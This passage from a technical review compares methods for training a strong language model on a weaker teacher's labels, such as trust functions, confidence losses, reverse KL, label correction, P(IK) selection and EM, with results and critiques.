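| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels, two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels, most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
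| Most confident, with five solved examples in the teacher's prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Weak labels, highest trust score | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Ground truth | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Choosing labels by confidence was barely better than choosing at random for the first pair and slightly worse for the second. The trust function came close to ground truth for both. Its average purity was 93% with the OLMo teacher, which had a test accuracy of only 43.1%, and 98% with the Qwen teacher, which had a test accuracy of only 52.6%.

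*Trust Functions* reports these results as "recovery," which is easy to confuse with PGR but is measured from the student's accuracy before training instead of the teacher's accuracy. For OLMo2-13B, the untrained student is already so much better than its teacher that its PGR is 0.81. Training on random weak labels raises the PGR only to 0.83, a recovery of 12%, while using the trust function raises it to 0.99, a recovery of 96%. Recovery is therefore the more informative measure here.

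### Where the gain comes from

For OLMo2-13B, about four fifths of the trust function's total advantage over random weak labels comes from one dataset, OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On that dataset, random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while the trust function raised it to 78.8%. On the other four datasets, the advantage averages 1.6 points.

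The trust function also did suspiciously well on OpenBookQA. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was at least 0.996 on the two ARC science datasets, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two datasets. MMLU's training questions may include questions from OpenBookQA and ARC, in which case the trust function would have been trained on some of the answers. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to the size of MMLU's training data. Without a check for overlap, the other two datasets are a better guide to how well a trust function transfers.

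The other experiments don't depend on MMLU. In one, Llama 3.1-8B learned to solve competition math problems from labels produced by a smaller model, Gemma 3-1B. The student scored 45.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels lowered its score to 43.0%, and training on the most confident ones lowered it to 41.3%. Training on the labels selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from ground-truth labels.

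On chess puzzles, with a trust function trained on other puzzles, the results depended on the model family. Qwen3-14B reached 44.1% with the trust function, 38.1% with random weak labels and 39.9% with ground truth. When each trained Qwen student became the teacher of the next larger model, the last student reached 48.2%. OLMo2-13B reached only 41.5% with the trust function, compared with 54.5% with ground truth.

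How can filtered weak labels beat ground truth? The researchers offer three explanations, all based on chess:

- **Easier examples.** The trust function favored easier puzzles, which might help a student learn. But when the researchers chose random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty, only the smaller students improved. The 14-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than with ordinary random labels.
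- **Better labels.** Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were stronger than the official solution, according to the chess engine Stockfish. Replacing the wrong labels with the official ones lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%, so this effect is real but small.
- **More consistent updates.** The selected examples pushed the student's internal state in more similar directions during training. This may make learning more stable, but the researchers didn't test whether it causes the improvement.

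The second experiment used official labels throughout. The student scored 43.6% when trained on the puzzles chosen by the trust function and 39.9% with ordinary ground-truth training. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the student was trained on, and neither purity nor difficulty fully explains it.

### Why confidence adds so little here

Filtering by confidence works only to the extent that correct labels get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The OLMo teacher answered 33.4% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A teacher that weak may assign high confidence for reasons that have little to do with the answer, such as the wording of an option. Adding five solved examples to its prompt improved the confidence-based filter by 2.8 points, which suggests that the original scores were a poor guide to which questions the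 teacher could answer. Filtering could add little with the Qwen teacher, because randomly chosen weak labels already came within a point of ground truth.

The trust function has two advantages over confidence. It can use information that is missing from the teacher's answer probabilities, and it has been trained on thousands of examples to recognize correct answers from the teacher's hidden state. On chess, its AUC was 0.96 when it read the last layer but 0.77 when it read the first, and only 0.74 when it read the last layer just before the teacher answered. Much of the useful signal therefore appears late in the teacher's processing, once it has produced an answer. The experiments don't include a score trained on the answer probabilities alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the hidden state and how much from the extra ground truth.

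The trust function is also specific to the type of task it was trained on. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.92 for the one trained on MMLU. The chess-trained function's scores were still well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points, but they were almost useless for deciding which labels to keep.

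## Mixing the student's own predictions into the training target

A training target that blends the weak label with the student's own prediction can correct errors that a filter could only discard, because the student may be right where the teacher is wrong. The best-known version is the auxiliary confidence loss from Burns and colleagues' 2023 study. It requires no ground truth or separate reliability score, and it was the best method in that study for language tasks.

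### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

On a yes/no task, the student trains on

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened student prediction

The weak label is the teacher's probability of "yes." The hardened prediction is the student's current answer, written as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no." The weight α sets how much that answer counts in the target. The student trains on the target with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. This loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the target.

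Burns and colleagues used batches of 32 examples. For each batch:

1. The student gives every example a probability of "yes."
2. The method sets a threshold so that exactly half of these probabilities are above it. Those become 1 and the rest become 0.
3. The method mixes the hardened predictions with the weak labels.
4. The student takes one training step toward the mixed targets.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily during the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

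The idea is older than weak-to-strong research. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used a weighted average of the given label and the model's current prediction as the training target. This avoided the need to model the errors in the labels, which is hard when an output has many interacting parts, such as the positions of all the people in a photograph. Burns and colleagues also relate their loss to entropy minimization, which penalizes a model for uncertain predictions, and to self-training, in which a model trains on labels it produced. Both are standard methods for partly labeled datasets.

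### Which source prevails in a disagreement

Suppose the weak label is 0.2, meaning the teacher answers "no" with 80% confidence, and the student's prediction hardens to 1. With α = 0.25, the target is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40, which is below one half and so still favors the teacher's "no". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.60, which favors the student's "yes".

| α | Target if the weak label is 0.2 | Target if the weak label is 0.4 | Teacher confidence needed to prevail |
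|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | above 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | above 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | impossible |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | impossible |

When the teacher and student disagree, the target favors the weak label only if the teacher's confidence is above 1/[2(1 − α)]. This threshold reaches 100% at α = 0.5, so the target never favors the weak label at that value or higher. If α is exactly 0.5 and the weak label is hard, the result is a tie.

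After the warm-up, the target is always on the same side of one half as the student's hardened answer, regardless of which source is more confident. With a threshold of one half, a student probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. The teacher's confidence only affects how far the target is from one half. In the example of a thousand yes/no items, the targets would be on the correct side for 800 items, the same number the strong model gets right by itself.

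The weak labels can therefore change the student's answers mainly during the warm-up. At the start of training, those answers may be little better than guesses, and the student would train on them if α were high from the first batch. Starting α at 0 gives the student time to learn from the weak labels what the task is.

The warm-up is short, though. Burns and colleagues trained for up to two passes through the data, and for the largest students α reaches 0.5 about a quarter of the way through the first pass. The student sees most examples for the first time after that point, when it has not yet trained on their weak labels. This gives some of the protection of held-out folds, but only until the second pass.

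An error that survives the warm-up can reinforce itself. Suppose the correct answer is "yes," the weak label is 0.8, and the student's probability is 0.4. With a threshold of one half, the student's prediction hardens to 0. At α = 0.25, the target is 0.6, and the weak label corrects the mistake. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.2, so training on this example pushes the student's probability further from the correct answer and makes it even more likely to harden to 0 the next time. Only training on other examples can then correct the error. If the student's probability had been 0.6 instead of 0.4, the target at α = 0.75 would have been 0.95, which reinforces the correct answer.

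### Why half of each batch is "yes"

If the student drifts toward answering "yes" to everything, a fixed threshold hardens its predictions to "yes" and training on them reinforces the drift. Hardening exactly half of each batch to "yes" prevents this, but it can reverse some of the student's predictions. For example, a probability of 0.65 hardens to 0 if half of the batch is above 0.7.

The rule assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes." Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to make this approximately true, but a random batch of 32 rarely has exactly 16 of each answer. The count is off by a little more than two on average, so even a perfect student would get about two wrong hardened labels per batch. In a dataset where only 10% of the answers are "yes," at least 40% of the hardened labels would be wrong. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the right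 share from the weak teacher's predictions. They consider the balancing step practical only for tasks with few classes. The step made little difference for most models and datasets, but it made a significant difference in a few cases.

### Results on 22 language tasks

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on 22 yes/no language tasks covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 with ordinary training to nearly 0.80. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling, even with the smallest teachers.

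The benefit depended on a large gap between teacher and student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, on datasets where larger models performed worse even with ground-truth labels. The gap may matter because it affects how often the student is right when the two models disagree. A very large student is probably right in most of its disagreements with a tiny teacher, so giving weight to the student's predictions helps. When the two are closer in ability, the student is right in a smaller share of disagreements, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

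Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 model and most of the datasets for the final test, so overtuning probably doesn't explain the large improvement. But the 0.80 is a median for one extreme pair of models, on yes/no questions only. For chess puzzles, the best method was instead a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next. For reward models, it was to train the student on the text of the responses, without preference labels, before training it on the weak labels.

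### Copying the teacher's errors

The loss is meant to stop the student from learning the teacher's mistakes. One way to measure this copying is to count how often the two models give the same answer to test questions. On a yes/no task, if they agree more often than the teacher is right, they must share some errors. In the example of a thousand items, the sources agree on 74%, although the teacher is right on only 70%.

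Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary training, students often agreed with their teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly on questions the teacher had gotten wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth, which it had never seen, more often than it matched its teacher. The loss also reduced the benefit of using ground truth to choose when to stop training. For large gaps between teacher and student, stopping at the best point would have added about 0.15 to PGR with ordinary training, but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

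Yao and colleagues, in their work on calibration and weak-to-strong learning, prove a related limit on how far the student's error can differ from the teacher's. The difference is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models' probabilities. Ordinary training minimizes this disagreement, so the more closely a student fits its weak labels, the less it can improve on them. The limit applies whether the student does better or worse than its teacher, so a student that disagrees more can also do worse.

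Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones in the 2023 experiments, even though they have more capacity to learn them. This may only be because small models' errors are hard for large models to predict, which may not be true of human errors.

Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the kind of error in the labels. In one experiment on science questions, the teacher and the student were both simple classifiers that used features from the same language model. The teacher used only some of these features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and the student barely improved on them. The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by starting from the correct labels and flipping some at random. A student trained on these did much better than its labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

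In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that revealed whether the teacher considered the answer correct, so the student could copy the teacher just by reading the question. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty of its average PGR (±0.108) was larger than the average itself.

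The loss offers little protection here because once the student has learned to repeat the weak label, its hardened prediction is the same as that label, and mixing the two leaves the target unchanged. The loss can correct a teacher's error only if the student still gives the right answer when α rises.

### A replication with open models

In its replication, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to teach Llama 3 (8 billion). It set α to 0.5. Because it processed examples one at a time, it used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets.

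The evidence for an average improvement is weak. A *t*-test for the mean gave *p* = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave *p* = 0.079. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the loss had no effect.) A test that only counts how many datasets improved or got worse would give about 0.013. The loss therefore seems to have helped on most datasets, usually by a small amount, and to have hurt by more on some others.

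EleutherAI points out that the 2023 results also showed little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. Its replication therefore provides little evidence about the result for the largest gap between the weak and strong models. Checking that result would require a much larger student.

EleutherAI's other changes worked no better. The confidence-window loss skipped examples on which the student was already confident, so the weak labels could not directly overturn those predictions. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. A third method used simple classifiers, trained on the strong model's internal activations, to remove or replace suspicious weak labels. This method generally did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that these changes may not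 have helped because ordinary training already brings out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks.

### Losses that slow the pull of the weak label

Other losses can preserve the student's confident predictions without always favoring them over the teacher's labels. In the product loss, which Burns and colleagues also tried, the target is proportional to the teacher's probability times the student's. When the classes are equally common, this is the same as adding the two sources' log-odds, so it assumes that the sources are conditionally independent. That assumption fails once the student starts learning from the weak labels.

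If the weak label is 0.2 and the student's probability is 0.9, the combined odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the target is 0.69. The target is still above 0.5, as the student's probability is, but it is lower than 0.9. After the student moves toward it, the method multiplies the student's new odds by the same weak-label odds and gets a lower target. With enough repetition, the student switches to the teacher's answer.

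In preliminary tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat ordinary training but did poorly compared with the auxiliary confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. But the product loss treats each example separately, without a threshold for the batch, so it might be easier to adapt to tasks where the model writes text.

An entropy loss uses the student's raw probability instead of the hardened prediction, which penalizes uncertainty. Burns and colleagues found it useful when they trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but generally worse than the auxiliary confidence loss when they fine-tuned the whole model. EleutherAI found no convincing benefit from the entropy loss.

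Another approach is to reverse the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and its value depends on their order. In the usual order, the loss heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has some probability under the teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swap the order. They argue that this lets the student fit the teacher's confident predictions without fitting the noise in the rest. They test both reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy, which differ by a term for the student's uncertainty.

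The table compares these losses on a single example with a weak label of 0.2 and a student that currently answers "yes." The middle columns show how strongly each loss pushes the student toward "no," measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds. The last column gives the probability the student would settle at if it trained on this example alone. The threshold is 0.5, and α is 0.5 where it applies.

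| Loss | Push at 0.60 | Push at 0.90 | Push at 0.99 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Entropy loss | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Product loss | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 |

Only the auxiliary confidence loss keeps the student's answer at "yes." With the other losses, the student eventually adopts the weak label. But the product loss and the two reverse losses barely move a student that already gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, whereas ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student harder the more confident it is. In a short training run, these three losses may therefore preserve the student's confident answers from pretraining, whether they are right or wrong.

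### How the reverse losses performed

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested the reverse losses on two datasets of preferences between chat responses, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, each with 4,000 weakly labeled examples. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary version in 10. With Pythia models, the reverse losses won only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that Pythia teachers make less noisy labels, which leaves less to gain. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the reverse losses won every comparison, but by at most 0.7 percentage points, with accuracies between 95% and 97%.

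The differences were larger when the researchers added errors by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the weak labels. With 30% of the labels swapped, a GPT-2 Medium student reached 81.6% with ordinary cross-entropy and 89.5% with reverse cross-entropy. With half of the labels swapped, reverse KL reached only 45.4%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary KL. Each figure comes from a single run, and randomly swapped labels are easier to overcome than a teacher's systematic errors.

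The researchers also combined reverse cross-entropy with the auxiliary confidence loss. This worked better than pairing the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and adding the confidence loss brought a modest improvement overall. They kept α at 0.2 because they used batches of 16 and worried that the student's hardened predictions would be unstable. At that setting, with ordinary cross-entropy, the mixed target still favors the weak label whenever the teacher is more than 62.5% confident. The experiment therefore tests a much milder intervention than the one from 2023.

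Reverse KL also has a theoretical guarantee. If the student retrains only its last layer, and some version of that layer would make it perfectly accurate, its error will be lower than its teacher's by at least the disagreement between them. The proof also requires that the average of any two classifiers the student could learn is itself one it could learn. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that modern classifiers typically violate this condition because of the step that turns their outputs into probabilities. Their own result doesn't need this condition, but it includes an extra error term that may cancel the gain.

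Xu and colleagues also show that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to a teacher's uncertainty. If a weak label is 0.5, for example, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student toward 0.5, which can erase a correct and confident prediction, while reverse cross-entropy does not pull it in either direction. In their experiments, combining the two losses consistently improved the student.

### A separate weight for each example

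A fixed α gives the student's answer the same weight on every example. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace it with a weight, β, that they compute for each image. They say this adaptive confidence loss lets the student rely on its own prediction in some cases and on the teacher's in others, depending on confidence. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) lists both confidence losses among its methods for image classification and describes the adaptive one in the same way.

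The published formula appears to do the opposite. It simplifies to

β = q / (p + q)

where p is the student's probability for its own answer and q is its probability for the teacher's answer. In a two-class disagreement, q = 1 − p, so β is also 1 − p. A student with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 60% confidence gets 0.4. The teacher's confidence does not affect β at all. Reversing the signs of the exponents in the original formula would give β = p, which fits the description, so the formula may contain a sign error.

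Guo and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In the experiment closest to weak-to-strong learning, five students trained only on their teachers' labels. The teachers averaged 70.6% accuracy, and the same students reached 78.5% when trained on ground-truth labels.

| Training method | Average accuracy | PGR from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft labels | 75.6% | 0.63 |
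| Auxiliary confidence loss | 76.1% | 0.69 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 76.4% | 0.73 |

The adaptive loss beat the fixed-weight version for all five pairs, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the improvement came from giving the student's answer *less* weight where the student was more confident.

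## Choosing or computing a label for each example

Other methods choose or compute a label for each example before the student trains on it, rather than blending weak labels and strong predictions in the training target. Some replace a weak label when the strong model gives it a low probability, some use the strong prediction only when it is probably correct, and some compute a new probability from both sources.

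### Replacing improbable labels

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, describe a rule that needs only the given labels and a classifier trained on them. It compares two of the classifier's probabilities for each example:

ratio = probability of the given label / probability of the classifier's top class

If the ratio is below a threshold δ, the top class replaces the given label. If the given label is already the top class, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

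Suppose an image has the label "cat," and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.24, "dog" 0.60 and "fox" 0.16. The ratio is 0.24/0.60 = 0.40. With δ = 0.9 the label becomes "dog," and with δ = 0.3 it stays "cat."

On a yes/no task, the rule replaces a label when the classifier's confidence in the other answer is above 1/(1 + δ). This threshold is 67% for δ = 0.5 and 53% for δ = 0.9. Zheng and colleagues recommend a δ slightly below 1, so in practice the rule uses the classifier's answer in almost every disagreement, however confident the teacher is.

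It may seem odd that a classifier trained on wrong labels can help find them. It can because random errors shift its probabilities in a predictable way. Let a be the share of true "no" items that have the label "yes," and b the share of true "yes" items that have the label "no." If these rates are the same for every input, then

probability of a "yes" label = (1 − a − b) × probability that the truth is "yes" + a

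With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, an item equally likely to be "yes" or "no" gets the label "yes" 60% of the time. A "yes" label is therefore probably right only if its probability is above 0.6, and a "no" label only if its probability is above 0.4. Any label with a probability below 0.4 is probably wrong.

In general, that cutoff is (1 − |a − b|)/2. A cutoff of 0.4 corresponds to δ = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With δ = 1, the rule would also replace "no" labels whose probability is between 0.4 and 0.5, even though those labels are more likely right than wrong. The safe threshold therefore depends on the error rates, which are unknown without ground truth.

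### What the guarantee covers

Zheng and colleagues prove that few correct labels fall below the cutoff. The probability that a label is both correct and below it is at most proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the classifier's largest error in estimating how likely each label is, and λ depends on how quickly examples thin out near a 50/50 split. A label counts as correct here if it is the more probable class for that input, even if the example's true label differs.

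They also give an upper limit on the chance that the rule replaces a label with a wrong one. This limit is the sum of a similar term, which grows if δ is badly chosen, and the share of examples on which neither the given label nor the classifier's top class is correct. In the example of a thousand yes/no items, that share is the 12% on which both sources are wrong.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

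1. The chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class, not on the input.
2. The classifier's probabilities are close to the actual label frequencies for every input.
3. Few examples are close to a 50/50 split between classes.

Zheng and colleagues checked the third assumption on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and found that it held well. With 20% of the labels corrupted, almost all the labels to which the classifier gave low confidence were wrong.

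The second assumption fails if the classifier memorizes its training labels, because it then gives every label a probability near 1 and the rule changes no labels. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues first train on the original labels for 25 to 30 passes through the data, usually too few for memorization to set in. They then add a penalty for departing from the model's earlier predictions. After ten more passes, they start correcting the labels as training continues.

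On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, this procedure raised test accuracy from 83.1% to 88.7%. With 80% noise, accuracy rose only from 47.6% to 49.2%. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million images with naturally occurring label errors, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.5% or 71.7% (the paper gives both figures). The Clothing1M result is more relevant to weak teachers, because the CIFAR-10 errors were generated to satisfy the first assumption.

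A weak teacher may violate that assumption badly. Suppose the earlier teacher that favors long answers marks 95% of them as correct. A classifier trained on its labels will learn to give long answers a 95% chance of being labeled "correct." For a long wrong answer that the teacher accepted, the ratio is 1, so the error stays. For one that the teacher rejected, the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the rule replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

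Prompting the strong model without training it would avoid this bias, but the proof doesn't apply to the prompted model's probabilities, because they are not estimates of how often the teacher gives each label.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* also assumes that errors depend only on the true class, but it uses a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability the model gives to "dog" on held-out examples labeled "dog". An example counts as a mislabeled dog if it has another label and its probability of "dog" reaches the threshold. If an example reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method chooses the most probable of them.

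Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog." An image labeled "fox" with a probability of 0.9 for "dog" counts as a mislabeled dog. If the probabilities are 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox," the image reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. The likelihood ratio would be 0.33, so Zheng and colleagues' rule would change the label to "dog" at their recommended thresholds.

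The class thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class. If the model gives "dog" too much probability on every example, the threshold for "dog" also rises, whereas comparing each label with the model's top class would flag too many examples as dogs.

The counts also give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose 500 examples have the label "yes." Of these, 360 count as "yes," 40 count as "no," and 100 reach neither threshold. Scaling the first two counts up to a total of 500 gives an estimated 450 correct labels and 50 wrong ones.

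Confident learning then removes the suspicious examples instead of relabeling them, because repeated relabeling can fail to converge. One version removes the examples counted as mislabeled. Another removes as many examples as there are estimated errors, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability. The final training gives extra weight to classes that lost a larger share of their examples.

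Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find the errors exactly, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. The proof requires each label to be more common for its own class than for any other, and every prediction to stay on the correct side of its threshold. The second condition is hard for a real model to meet.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 with human judgments of the same images and found that they did not match. Confident learning may flag a correct label because the model has difficulty with an image that people find easy.

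### Using the strong prediction when the model probably knows

A strong model's probability for an answer is one possible sign that it knows the answer. Lang and colleagues instead train the strong model to predict whether it will get a question right. They call this estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know," and take the idea from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. Their selective method works as follows:

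1. The strong model answers questions from another dataset, usually ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. Each question gets the label "I know" if the model's answer is correct and "I don't know" if it is wrong.
2. The strong model, with an added classification layer, trains to predict these labels. This step needs ground truth, although not for the target task.
3. On the target task, the student trains on the strong model's own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8.
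4. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment based on similar examples.

A 14-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 99.6% for the question of whether "cancer" is the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. For an item that calls the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles "respiratory sacs," P(IK) was 12.7%, so the student would train on the weak label.

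The adjustment in the fourth step is

smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

The average gives more weight to examples whose representations in the strong model are similar. It uses the strong model's answers where P(IK) is high and weak labels elsewhere. If the weak label is 0.30 and the average is 0.90, the smoothed label is 0.36. Smoothing can reverse the teacher's answer only if the teacher's confidence is below about 56%. The published formula includes the example itself in the average, which makes the adjustment smaller.

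The selective method chooses between the weak teacher's label and the strong model's answer using only P(IK). Suppose P(IK) is 0.85 and the teacher gives the opposite answer with 95% confidence. If both figures are calibrated and the sources are conditionally independent, the odds are 19 to 5.7 in the teacher's favor, so the weak label has a 77% chance of being right. The method would still use the strong model's answer because it ignores the teacher's confidence.

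### Results of selective training

Lang and colleagues tested the method on three yes/no tasks: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (reading questions) and CosmosQA (questions about everyday situations). The table shows accuracy with Qwen-1.8B as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student. In "joint training", which is also part of the full method, the student trains on the weak labels and the P(IK) task at the same time.

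| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Smoothing only | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| Joint training only | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Joint training and switching | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

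The full method has a PGR of 0.71 on SciQ, 0.41 on BoolQ and 0.45 on CosmosQA. It beat four other losses that Lang and colleagues tested, although on BoolQ it led the best of them by only 0.06.

Much of the improvement may come from joint training, which accounts for 1.88 of the 2.50 points that the full method gains over ordinary training on SciQ, 1.71 of 2.54 on BoolQ, and 0.90 of 2.48 on CosmosQA. The P(IK) labels contain information about correct answers, and learning to predict them may teach the student something about judging answers in general. That would explain why the share is largest on SciQ, which is also about science.

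Switching to joint training adds another 0.25 points on SciQ, 0.55 on BoolQ and 0.85 on CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues conclude that the P(IK) classifier matters most, because removing it lowers accuracy the most. But removing it also removes joint training, so that comparison can't show how much the choice of labels contributes.

The result for smoothing is also hard to interpret. Smoothing alone improved the SciQ result by 1.76 points, even though it can reverse only weak labels close to 0.5. On CosmosQA it made no difference. The tables have no error bars, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

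With GPT-2 as a much weaker teacher, the selective method reached 83.3% on SciQ, 68.6% on BoolQ and 75.1% on CosmosQA, compared with 77.9%, 65.9% and 72.0% for ordinary training. On BoolQ, the auxiliary confidence loss had left the student below its teacher. Limiting the strong model's influence to questions with a high P(IK) may have prevented this. Even so, the PGR on BoolQ was only 0.15.

### How well P(IK) transfers

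The method depends on P(IK) scores remaining useful on a new task. Lang and colleagues tested this by using AUC to measure how well the scores separate questions the model can answer from those it can't.

| Test data | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
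| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scores transferred well between the two science datasets and fairly well to reading questions. On math, the ARC-trained classifier did slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues see the results as evidence of some generalization across tasks and difficulty levels, but the two hardest datasets had the worst scores. This is a serious limitation because weak-to-strong learning is meant for hard tasks.

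The choice of training data for P(IK) mattered less for final accuracy on the easier tasks. With P(IK) trained on CosmosQA, Winogrande or ARC, the student scored between 89.8% and 90.7% on SciQ, compared with 88.1% for ordinary training. This fits with the small contribution of the switch, since the exact P(IK) scores don't matter much if most of the gain comes from joint training.

### Computing a posterior label

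A posterior label is the probability of each answer given both sources. It updates the strong model's probability, called the prior, using the weak label and a model of the teacher's errors. Kerrigan and colleagues used this calculation, with a confusion matrix as the error model, to combine human and machine labels. Without ground truth, the error rates in the matrix have to be estimated too.

Expectation-maximization, or EM, estimates the labels and the error rates by alternating between them:

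1. Start with a guess for the teacher's error rates.
2. Use those rates to compute a posterior label for each example.
3. Treat the posteriors as provisional truth and work out how often the teacher would be wrong.
4. Use the new rates to recompute the posteriors, and repeat until the rates stop changing.

The thousand yes/no items show how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the strong model gives every answer 80% confidence, which matches its accuracy, and EM uses a single error rate for the teacher, starting with a guess of 30%, which is correct.

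When the teacher and the strong model agree, the odds that their answer is right are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or about 9.3, so the teacher has a 9.7% chance of being wrong. When they disagree, the odds that the strong model is right are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7), or about 1.7, so the teacher has a 63% chance of being wrong. With 740 agreements and 260 disagreements, the expected number of teacher errors is about 72 + 164 = 236, and the teacher's estimated error rate falls from 30% to 23.6%.

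| Stage | Teacher's error rate | Chance that the weak label is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 30.0% | 37% |
| After one update | 23.6% | 45% |
| After two updates | 19.7% | 51% |
| Final estimate | 10.0% | 69% |
| Truth | 30.0% | 31% |

EM started with the correct error rate and ended with an estimate a third of that. Its final posteriors are higher for the weak label in every disagreement, so the resulting labels are only 70% accurate, compared with 80% from always using the strong prediction.

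The method goes wrong because it assumes the two sources make independent errors. If they did, they would agree on 620 items, and the estimate would stay at 30%. In the example, they agree on 740 because they share more mistakes than chance would produce, and EM treats the extra agreement as evidence that the teacher is accurate. More iterations can't correct this. Learning error rates without ground truth requires assumptions of this kind.

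The prior matters just as much. Suppose the sources agreed on 700 of the 1,000 items and their errors were independent. The teacher would then have to be 100% accurate if the strong model is 70% accurate, 83% if it is 80%, and 75% if it is 90%. A miscalibrated prior therefore leads EM to the wrong error rate even when the errors are independent.

### A noise model that varies between examples

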